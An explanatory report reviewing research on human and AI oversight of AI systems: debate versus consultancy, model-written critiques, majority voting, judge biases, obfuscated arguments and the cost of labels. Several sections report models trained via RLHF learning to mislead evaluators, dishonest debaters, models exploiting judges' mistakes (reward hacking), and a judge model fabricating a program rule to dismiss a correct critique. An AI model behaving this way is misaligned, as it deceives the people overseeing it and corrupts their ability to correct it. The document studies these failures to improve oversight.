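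In the first pilot, with GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, with harder programs and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, judges were right in eight of ten debates and nine of ten consultancies. The samples are too small to compare the two methods. The researchers did not conclude that non-programmers can supervise programming, though the results might suggest it.

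The dishonest advisers were bad at lying. One program counted the sentences that begin with "I", and its input was "Hello world", so the answer was obviously zero. The consultant defending "one" started talking about metaphor and abstract logic, which made the judge suspicious. Other judges noticed debaters contradicting themselves. They could spot contradictions without understanding the code, but this would not protect them from a model that lied consistently. Some programs were also simple enough for a judge to work through by hand.

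The researchers tried to get more convincing lies from the models. Claude refused to help when its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On harder questions, both the honest and the dishonest models made too many mistakes. The team stopped the project in that form and did not report the outcome as evidence against debate. Judges could see through a lone dishonest adviser almost every time, so debate had no serious deception to overcome.

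The judges rarely used the search engine, and used it badly. Several searched for a variable name, a label the programmer made up, because they couldn't tell it from a word with a fixed meaning in the programming language. A reader of the report suggested asking both debaters what to search for. The judge could then use the debaters' knowledge, and each debater would have a reason to expose the other.

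### Critiques that point out a fault

Help seems to work better when it identifies a specific fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find faults in summaries of short texts. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in the video game Minecraft. One critique was that the summary should mention the game, and a reader can check this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

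Evaluators found about 50% more faults when they had critiques from a model. With critiques, they also found the intended fault 50% more often in summaries that a person had written to mislead. Most of the faults found with assistance came directly from the model's critiques. The evaluators' work was therefore closer to checking claims than searching for problems, and checking requires less knowledge. But the models also seemed to recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong, and evaluators would have to find those faults themselves.

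Programmers can benefit too. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle errors into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer errors than CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques.

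McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for example of a particular software library. The contractors had general skill from five years of Python, but they didn't necessarily know the code they were reviewing. The researchers believe some people could outperform the models, but these contractors were typical of the people who produced OpenAI's training data.

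CriticGPT sometimes reported errors that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critiques caught about as many real errors as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. So they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, and would have needed more knowledge to find errors the model had missed.

These results seem to conflict with Recchia and colleagues' finding that assistance did not help. A likely reason is that a critique shows readers what is wrong and where to look, while the freelancers got an argument for the model's answer and a list of topics. The tasks also differed. Readers could check a summary against a short text in front of them, while the freelancers had to find and understand the law.

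### Training, selection and practice

Practice alone has helped little in the experiments that measured it. Bowman and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer after every question, but their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work with the model. Three of the eight did not improve at all. Khan and colleagues trained all their judges, so we can't tell from their results how much the training contributed. To find out, someone would have to compare trained and untrained judges on the same debates, as researchers did for forecasters.

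Money has not clearly helped either. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning had no significant effect. In the second, later participants got revised instructions and $15 for each correct answer, but scored about the same as earlier ones.

Selecting people can matter a great deal, but it is easy to select for the wrong skill. The two participants Bowman and colleagues excluded scored 84% and 89% without help, while the others averaged 75% and 77% with the model. On these tasks, finding the right person would have helped more than providing an assistant. But the researchers thought one of the two was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, and neither skill necessarily makes someone a good judge of a debate.

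Tests of general reasoning have been weak predictors of accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, numeracy had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. Skill at formal logic had a correlation of 0.15, and a standard test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers showed no significant relationship. The best judges in Michael and colleagues' debates were far more accurate than the rest, so some people may really be better at judging, but these tests would not reliably identify them.

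Combining people's answers has had a clearer effect. When four of Bowman and colleagues' participants voted, with more confident votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% on the story questions but only from 75% to 78% on the exam questions. This may be because participants could check the stories themselves, while on the exam questions all four could have taken the same wrong fact from the same model.

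## Do human mistakes average out, or can they be exploited?

A developer who plans to deal with human error by hiring more people needs to know whether the extra votes will help as much as they did on Bowman and colleagues' story questions, or as little as they did on the exam questions.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose five people answer a question with two options. Each is right 60% of the time, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

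P(majority is right) = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%

The first term covers exactly three right answers, which can happen in ten ways, and the other two cover four and five. A vote of 25 such people would be right 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 would be right 98% of the time.

If each person is right only 40% of the time, voting makes the answer less accurate. A majority vote is right 32% of the time with five people, 15% with 25, and only 2% with 101.

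An average of 60% can also hide questions that most people get wrong. Suppose that on two-thirds of questions the faults are easy to see and each person is right 80% of the time. On the other third, most people stop at a misleading summary, and each person is right only 20% of the time. The average is still 60%, but a vote of five is now right 65% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 67%. Voting also lowers accuracy on the hard questions. One reader in five would have found page 140 of the drug report, but a majority of five gets such a question right only 6% of the time.

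People can also make the same mistakes because they share a source. If all five repeat what one adviser told them, and the adviser is right 60% of the time, so is the majority. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, gives a formula for cases between this one and full independence. It implies that

Equivalent number of independent people = number of people / (1 + (number of people − 1) × correlation between their errors)

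With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, five people are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. *SLMJury* reports a similar result for models. Its best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes.

### Who chooses the cases that people get wrong

Reviewers who demonstrate how to assess a trial usually make their mistakes before the system has learned anything. Some of these mistakes are slips, and adding more demonstrations dilutes them. A shared habit, such as trusting the summary, stays in the data no matter how many reviewers the developer hires, but training does not reward the system for making the habit more common.

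Evaluators judge what the agent produces, so training the agent can change how often they are wrong. Suppose they would overrate one in 100 drug assessments if the agent wrote them at random. But training moves the agent towards whatever scores highest. If it tries 1,000 assessments, about ten will be overrated, and if those ten get the top scores, the agent may learn to write only that kind. The evaluators would then be wrong nearly every time, although their ability had not changed.

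Decomposition involves both kinds of error. Ought's participants disagreed widely about single steps, which more votes can partly fix, but if nobody thinks to ask a question, the whole group shares the mistake. Debate judges, like evaluators, read what AI systems wrote to win their approval, but in debate a second system gains if it can expose the error the first one depends on.

### Evaluators before and after training

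In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects evaluators' accuracy. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model. The team trained some small language models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and argue for their answers, and others to write programs. People evaluated the models' work from before and after this training without knowing which was which.

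For the stories, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Most of them were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could look at the story but didn't have time to read all of it. For the programs, ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

| Task | Basis of the training signal | Evaluators wrong before training | Evaluators wrong after training |
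|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | People's general preferences between chatbot replies | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Story questions | Judgments from Khan and colleagues' experiment | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | Simple automatic tests, in place of human evaluators | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models were trained to win people's approval, but nobody asked them to mislead anyone. After training, their work was barely more correct, yet the share that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. In the second row, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

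In the second row, evaluators were right 57.1% of the time before the model was trained and 41.5% of the time after. If five of them had voted, with independent mistakes and the same accuracy on every question, the majority would have been right about 63% of the time before training and 34% after. Adding evaluators would therefore have made the verdicts more accurate for the untrained model but less accurate for the trained one.

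The short time limits make this close to a worst case, and the models were small even by 2024 standards. But giving the people who supply the training data more time might not be enough. Khan and colleagues' judges had no time limit, and the signal based on their judgments led to the largest increase in errors. Those judges couldn't read the stories, though, so the extra time did not let them check an argument against the full text.

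### Judges who already have an opinion

Debate gives an opponent a reason to point out an error, but a judge with a firm opinion may not listen. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block particles less well than surgical ones. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

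Judges first gave their own answer, then followed three rounds of either debate between two copies of GPT-4o or consultancy with a single copy. They could ask questions in both formats. The experiment produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
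| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's final accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than consultancy's overall and 15 points higher among mainstream judges. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Both groups improved by about seven points after a debate. Debate's advantage was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptics slightly more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Sceptics may be harder for a lone adviser to persuade.

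The two groups also began with nearly the same accuracy, so general views about COVID-19 did little to predict who would get a specific claim right. Confidence mattered more, and a firmly held error could survive even when an opponent exposed it. Judges who were wrong but had little confidence in their answer corrected it in 61.5% of debates, compared with only 33.3% for those who were wrong and strongly confident.

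Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so a developer would have done better to ignore the consultancy judges' confidence.

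### People who start out wrong

The 2026 paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tested people on subjects they knew little about. Its debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants held a false belief about the general topic, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Someone who believes that will probably get more specific questions about supersonic flight wrong.

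The experiment recorded 507 human decisions across five formats. In the basic debate format, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Each person judged only one debate, so unlike Rahman and colleagues' judges, they could not learn from earlier sessions.

The debate group's gain is encouraging, but its low starting point calls for some caution, because people who had guessed badly by chance would on average move back towards 50% if they guessed again. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged these debates, too few to establish that 57.6% is better than guessing. Another group's final question was about a related subject that the debate had not covered. That group got 58.4% of answers right, which was not significantly better than chance either.

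Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate groups of judges would have been if they had voted. With a simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in any format. Most of this improvement came from the debates. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debates, so voting added about one point and weighting by confidence added about three more. Three judges with that accuracy who made mistakes independently would reach 67% with a simple majority, so the judges probably shared some of their mistakes.

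Even so, debate and voting could work well together. Before the debate, people in the basic format were right 41.3% of the time, and a majority vote of five independent people with that accuracy would be right only 34% of the time. If each person were right 57.6% of the time, the majority would be right 64% of the time. Extra votes help only when each person is right more than half the time, so debate may be most useful when it raises people's accuracy from below 50% to above it.

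### Two papers that disagree about AI judges

The same two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about AI judges. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates while playing personas, each based on one human participant's background and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Every kind of AI judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

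Carro and colleagues found no such pattern. Without any added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and three small open models also got worse. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate was no better than consultancy.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Rahman and colleagues compared AI judges after debate and after consultancy, while Carro and colleagues emphasised the change from the judge's own first answer. Their larger models often began at around 85% accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they had less room to improve than the human judges, who began at 41.3%. Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges were after they improved.

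Another difference is that Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite, while Carro and colleagues gave theirs no documents the judge didn't have. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate has tended to look better when debaters can bring up evidence the judge has not seen.

The added beliefs also differed in how directly they bore on the question. A persona who doubts vaccines may have no view on how well a cloth mask works, but a judge told to believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed has practically been given the wrong answer to a question about the market for them. When Claude Sonnet 4 had instructions like these, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates. The same instructions told it to change its mind if it met strong reasons, and Carro and colleagues suspect that this conflict explains some of their mixed results. The conflict also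 makes the model a poor substitute for a person who sincerely holds a false belief.

AI judges can also err mostly in one direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the paper on Elasky and colleagues' experiment, reports that in five of its sets of debates, between 67% and 100% of the judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. Judges who heard only one side also tended to accept plausible-looking accounts. Training against judges like these would reward plausible wrong answers more often than it penalised correct ones.

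### The way a case is presented

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgment that shifts with the context as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues measured such a bias in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They had AI models write 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side presented its case in a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, while the facts of the story stayed the same.

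Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulated style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of such styles may be smaller.

This is a systematic error, but it doesn't necessarily favour falsehood. If training taught both debaters the same tricks, the effects might roughly cancel. The study didn't test whether training would teach both sides the same tricks, because it trained no debaters, or whether the effects would cancel, because it manipulated only one side at a time. The greater danger for debate is an error that only the dishonest side can use.

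Noticing the manipulation seemed to help, but only 88 judges (30%) correctly identified which side was using it. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have been more critical of a side they had already rejected.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Developers could make an order effect favour both sides equally by showing each order to half of the judges. In this experiment, though, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves.

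### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even a judge with no biases would struggle with some arguments. In human debates about physics problems, reported in 2020, dishonest debaters could often build a long argument for a false answer without either side knowing which step was wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

For example, a quick test can prove that a number hundreds of digits long is the product of smaller ones, even when nobody knows what they are. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number has no factors. They pick a point in the range of possible factors and claim that there are none below it and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

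In the drug debate, the honest side could point to page 140. Suppose instead that the company's defence is a statistical argument of 200 steps, one of which is flawed. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step fails, so the most they can say about any one step is that it has a 99.5% chance of being right. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 190 for a 95% chance.

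A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound 200-step argument, saying that it must contain an error somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who doubts it but can't point to an error. The honest debater may have better grounds for suspicion, perhaps because they have solved many similar problems and this approach looks wrong to them. But that experience is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

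Obfuscated arguments are a more basic threat to debate than a biased judge. Debate assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but both debaters may be unable to refute a lie supported by an obfuscated argument. Researchers had hoped that judges could trust an enormous argument after debaters examined only small parts of it. With obfuscated arguments, judges can safely trust only arguments that are short enough to check in full or whose conclusions would hold despite a few mistakes. Amplification has the same problem, because a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably, and that split can look just like a good one.

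Nobody knows how often this would happen with trained AI systems. The people who ran the physics debates found such arguments for every question they studied, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest debater would have a better chance in a subject where mistakes are easier to locate.

### Allowing for flawed judges

Training a model against an opponent seems to reduce exploitation even when the judge is unreliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI system. A model trained without an opponent learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and training two models to debate each other reduced this. The experiment used AI judges and problems with known answers, so it doesn't establish how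 human judges would fare. Carro and colleagues also cite another 2026 experiment on mathematics, in which debate training improved accuracy but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

A varied jury is another possible defence. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argued on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries might reduce the risk if their members had different weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues' judges might suit such a jury, since both groups were right about 70% of the time after a debate. Five independent judges with that accuracy would be right 84% of the time by majority vote. But jurors who read the same debate can all fall for the same misleading quotation, even if they have different politics, so their mistakes would not be fully independent.

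The evidence on discussion within juries is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who had read a debate were almost as accurate after discussing it (62.2%) as before (63.0%). Among AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied judges, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of three copies, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The judges in the varied panels differed in both model and persona, so either could explain the benefit. Having judges vote before they talk would at least keep a mistaken majority from persuading the one person who had noticed the problem.

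More time should help a judge who has the evidence but hasn't finished reading it, as in Wen and colleagues' three-minute evaluations. It helps less if the judge can't see the story, or ends up deferring to the model as some of Recchia and colleagues' participants did. Checking all 200 steps of the statistical argument at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours.

Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists from courts, where they can encourage slower and more consistent decisions. A debate judge might have to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before naming a winner. In the detective experiment, judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who noticed the physical evidence may have been better judges anyway, so the researchers want to test whether directing everyone's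 attention to it would help.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the debate itself by having one debater split a claim into parts and the other estimate how likely each part is to be true. Obfuscated arguments were hard to answer because a debater had to know where the flaw was, and this protocol removes that requirement. It comes with a mathematical guarantee that an honest argument will succeed, but only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion.

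The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that the protocol gets this stability from a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for each part of the claim, and that the vote assumes the pieces are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't verify this independence, and list it as an open problem. The post's author doesn't work on debate protocols and had not yet had a specialist check the analysis. In the drug report, for example, ten passages that repeat the summary on page 2 would get ten votes but contain only one piece of evidence.

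## What does a usable answer cost in each job?

Most remedies for human error take more paid time. Extra voters each have to read the material, and a judge who checks every step of an argument may need hours instead of minutes. A simple formula shows how the costs combine:

Cost of a usable answer = hourly pay × hours per item × people per item / share of answers kept

These estimates assume an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, with one person per item and every answer kept. He and colleagues' evaluators took about 57 seconds to choose between two chatbot replies, which comes to $0.32. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long replies to a difficult question about a document, which comes to $2.33. Judging one of Rahman and colleagues' debates took about 11 minutes,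 or $3.67. At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid their judges, judging the same debate would cost $6.42.

People differ widely around averages like these. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories. The median comparison took 5.2 minutes and cost $1.73, but individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. At the same hourly pay, the fastest reader would complete nearly four times as many comparisons as the slowest. The researchers found no sign that speed meant carelessness. The fastest reader kept a steady pace, and leaving out their answers changed the overall result about as much as leaving out those of much slower readers.

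### Repeats, screening and expertise

Developers rarely rely on one person's answer. *HREF* collected four labels for each item, and each label took about 180 seconds. At $1.00 per label, an item cost $4.00. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 84% of its main comparisons, which raises the cost of each usable one by 18%. With the same losses, the $4.00 item would cost $4.74. At the same hourly rate, Sun and colleagues' computer-use labels, which took 47 minutes each, would cost about $15.70 per label.

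Screening is a fixed cost, so it adds less to the cost of each session when the people chosen do more sessions. Screening Rahman and colleagues' 650 candidates for ten minutes each would cost about $2,170, or $2.42 for each of the 896 sessions they kept. That is two-thirds of the cost of the judging itself. With ten times as many sessions, screening would add 24 cents to each.

Hiring experts raises the cost of every job, but a good pointer can save more than their higher pay adds. Reading the whole drug report takes 400 minutes, which costs $133 for a layperson paid $20 an hour and $667 for a specialist who charges, say, $100. If a debater or an AI assistant directs the specialist to page 140, ten minutes of the specialist's time costs $17, much less than paying the layperson to read the whole report.

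The formula divides by the share of answers kept, not the share that are correct. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over their first guesses, or about seven more correct answers per 100 debates. At $3.67 per debate, each additional correct answer cost about $53.

### Pricing demonstration and decomposition

None of these studies used the same task for all four jobs, so the jobs' costs are not directly comparable. The figures below for demonstration and decomposition are based on reported working times, not financial records.

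| Job | Task | Human time | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Choose between two chatbot replies | 57 seconds | $0.32 |
| Evaluation | Choose between two long replies | 419 seconds | $2.33 |
| Judging | Judge one debate | 11 minutes | $3.67 |
| Demonstration | Steer a robot through cleaning a toilet | 90 seconds | $0.50 |
| Demonstration | Complete a professional's task (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 minutes | $135 |
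| Decomposition | Summarise one part of a book | 10 to 15 minutes | $3.33 to $5.00 |
| Decomposition | Solve one programming puzzle in ten-minute turns | About 12 hours | $235 |

The two demonstrations differ in price by a factor of 270, so demonstration is neither cheap nor expensive in general. The robot figure excludes the robot itself, the time spent resetting the scene and any review of the recordings. The professional task would cost $673 at $100 an hour.

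Decomposing the book-summary task saved money because a model did most of the pieces. One person needs over 13 hours to read and summarise a whole book, which costs more than $260. If people summarised all 200 or so passages separately, that bottom layer of summaries alone would cost between $667 and $1,000.

The puzzle figure comes from Ought's Relay project, which took 47 hours to solve four puzzles. One capable person working alone would have cost $7 to $30 per puzzle, though part of the difference between that and the relay's cost reflects the players' skill rather than the cost of splitting the work. There is still no price for splitting a question well. Ought fixed the length of each turn in advance, so the time a good split takes can't be worked out from its records.

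### What an answer teaches

The time an answer takes is a poor guide to how much a system learns from it. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to read two long replies and choose the better one. When annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, the task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone. Most of the work was reading and thinking about the replies, which they had to do anyway.

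The annotators disliked 4.7 passages per reply on average. A language model then rewrote these passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a new version of the reply, which was paired with the previous version as a training example and counted as the better one. Two replies therefore yielded 10.4 pairs on average, including the original comparison. At $20 an hour, the cost per pair fell from $2.33 to $0.24.

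But the number of pairs mattered little. The researchers trained several copies of a small model on different kinds of pairs, had people compare the results, and scored the models on the Elo scale used in chess. The model trained on all 1,303 rewriting steps scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary comparisons scored 1465, so the first would be expected to win about 73% of the time against the second. A model trained on only 277 rewriting steps, the number of pairs the other methods used, still scored 1620.

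Most of the benefit therefore came from what the pairs contained. Two separate replies differ in dozens of ways, and the better one is rarely better in all of them, whereas a rewritten reply differs from the original mainly in the passage somebody disliked. A reviewer who marks the sentence in the fluent drug assessment that treats hospital admissions as heart attacks teaches the system much more clearly than one who just picks the clumsy assessment. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 169-point gap ran from 4 to 247.

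Other additions to an answer are worth less. Asking He and colleagues' evaluators to explain each choice would raise the cost of an answer from $0.32 to about $1.85, and the explanations improved predictions of their choices by only a few percentage points. The researchers also recorded what evaluators clicked on and how long they looked at it. This information cost almost nothing to collect, but adding it often made the predictions worse.

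### A small human share

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one of the fuller accounts of a large project, estimates that each human-labelled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, which implies about 80,000 to 120,000 labels in all. Some researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the dollar figures understate the labour. At $20 an hour, a five-minute label would cost $1.67, more than twice the top of the estimated range.

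The project used these labels to guide AI models, which labelled far more pairs. The researchers trained a reward model, found human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and searched a large pool for similar pairs. AI models then labelled those, using the most similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, an automatic filter extended the process to tens of millions of pairs. People verified only a couple of percent of the final training data, but Liu and colleagues credit their work with most of the improvement.

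Their experiments support this. In the first round, filtering the new data with AI models and no human examples raised the reward model's average test score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the human-guided method reached 83, while a version without human guidance levelled off at 74 to 75. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs had almost no effect.

The benefit of human labels also depended on what the annotators had to work with. When they saw only the conversation and the two replies, their labels improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good reply to that question needed, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. A developer who buys the cheapest human labels may therefore lose most of the benefit of involving people.

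Liu and colleagues also show how to plan a budget. They assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, and $0.01 to filter a pair automatically. With $50,000, they suggest buying 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels, then filtering several million more pairs. But the two sets of labels would use up the whole budget. The money could instead cover, for example, 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided AI labels and 1.5 million filtered pairs. The human labels would take half the budget and cover less than 3% of the pairs.

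### How little a debate judge could read

A debate mainly takes up the judge's time, and it would take little if the judge could reach a verdict after reading a tiny part of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how small that part could be in theory. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) a judge must look up to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. The bits can come from the transcript or from the data the question is about. The measure does not count the length of the transcript, which may be enormous.

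The saving comes from cross-examination. Imagine a question whose answer depends on a calculation of about a million simple steps. One debater writes down the result of every step. If the final result is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from its inputs, and the opponent gives its number. The judge reads that number, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Three more bits give the step's claimed result and its two inputs, and the judge checks whether they fit together. In general:

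Bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. When a problem would take far too many steps to write out, the debaters first hold a longer debate. One of them then writes out the calculation a judge would do to decide that debate, and the other looks for an error in the calculation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with this method, the amount the judge must read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length for every problem in a class called PSPACE/poly. These are roughly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, given some fixed advice for inputs of each length. They also prove that any problem a judge can decide with so little reading belongs to this class. Debates of reasonable length can decide only problems in this class, however much the judge reads,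 so in theory the judge can decide the same problems while reading this little.

If every bit of a million-bit input can affect the answer, a judge needs at least about 20 look-ups, and the formula allows up to 43 if the judge's calculation takes a trillion steps. The paper says that only around 20 would be needed however complex the problem, but that figure is closer to a minimum than a guarantee. Even 43 bits is far less than anyone would read in an ordinary debate.

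The number of bits a judge reads is a poor guide to the wages needed for the work, though. The page number 140 takes eight bits to write down, but a judge may need ten minutes to understand the table on that page of the drug report. The proof also assumes that debaters can solve any problem and that the judge never makes a mistake. If a judge read each of 23 bits correctly 99% of the time and any mistake made the verdict wrong, they would be right only 79% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real models would need as little reading.

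*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the first assumption, arguing that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) measures something closer to labor cost, the number of human judgments a debate requires. But a judgment could take a second or a day, so a developer would still need to time it.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes when a person reviews a single model's claim through a series of small checks. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake, so past some point more checks make the review worse. For example, if each check exposes a false claim half the time, five checks let through about 3% of false claims and ten let through 0.1%. But if the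 person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, and any slip means rejection, a true claim survives five checks 77% of the time and ten checks 60% of the time.

### The case for AI labellers

Some developers would hand most of this work to AI systems. In an early version that Anthropic researchers described in 2022, a model compared replies using a written list of principles. Many other projects have since used AI labels. A million comparisons of long replies would cost $2.33 million if people made them at $20 an hour, but $50,000 at the five cents that Liu and colleagues assume for a guided AI label.

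AI labels also arrive faster than human ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that developers usually collect human labels in advance, which delays training and means the labels increasingly describe answers the model no longer gives. If models change every few weeks, they will change many times during nine months of annotation.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges with personas were more accurate than their human judges. Liu and colleagues found models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, where few annotators were specialists. For some pairs, they saw paying experts as the only practical alternative to using a model with search tools. An AI labeller that makes mistakes is still the better choice if a tired person with a minute to decide would do worse.

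A labeller may be weaker than the model it labels, but a critic can help. In the pairings where a critic helped in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's debate experiments, the weaker judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed work. The judge reached the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so a developer could skip the later rounds and save computing time.

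### Checking the labeller

Someone still has to check whether the AI labels are right. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the system on a small labelled sample before relying on it, to see whether the critic is more accurate than the judge alone and whether the judge checks what the critic says. In one pairing of less capable models, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only one side, but in only 31% when a critic was present.

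One of that pairing's failures shows why the sample matters. A program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge then wrote a careful-looking table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero, and rejected the criticism with high confidence. The program had no such rule, but anyone who read only the verdict and the table might have believed the judge.

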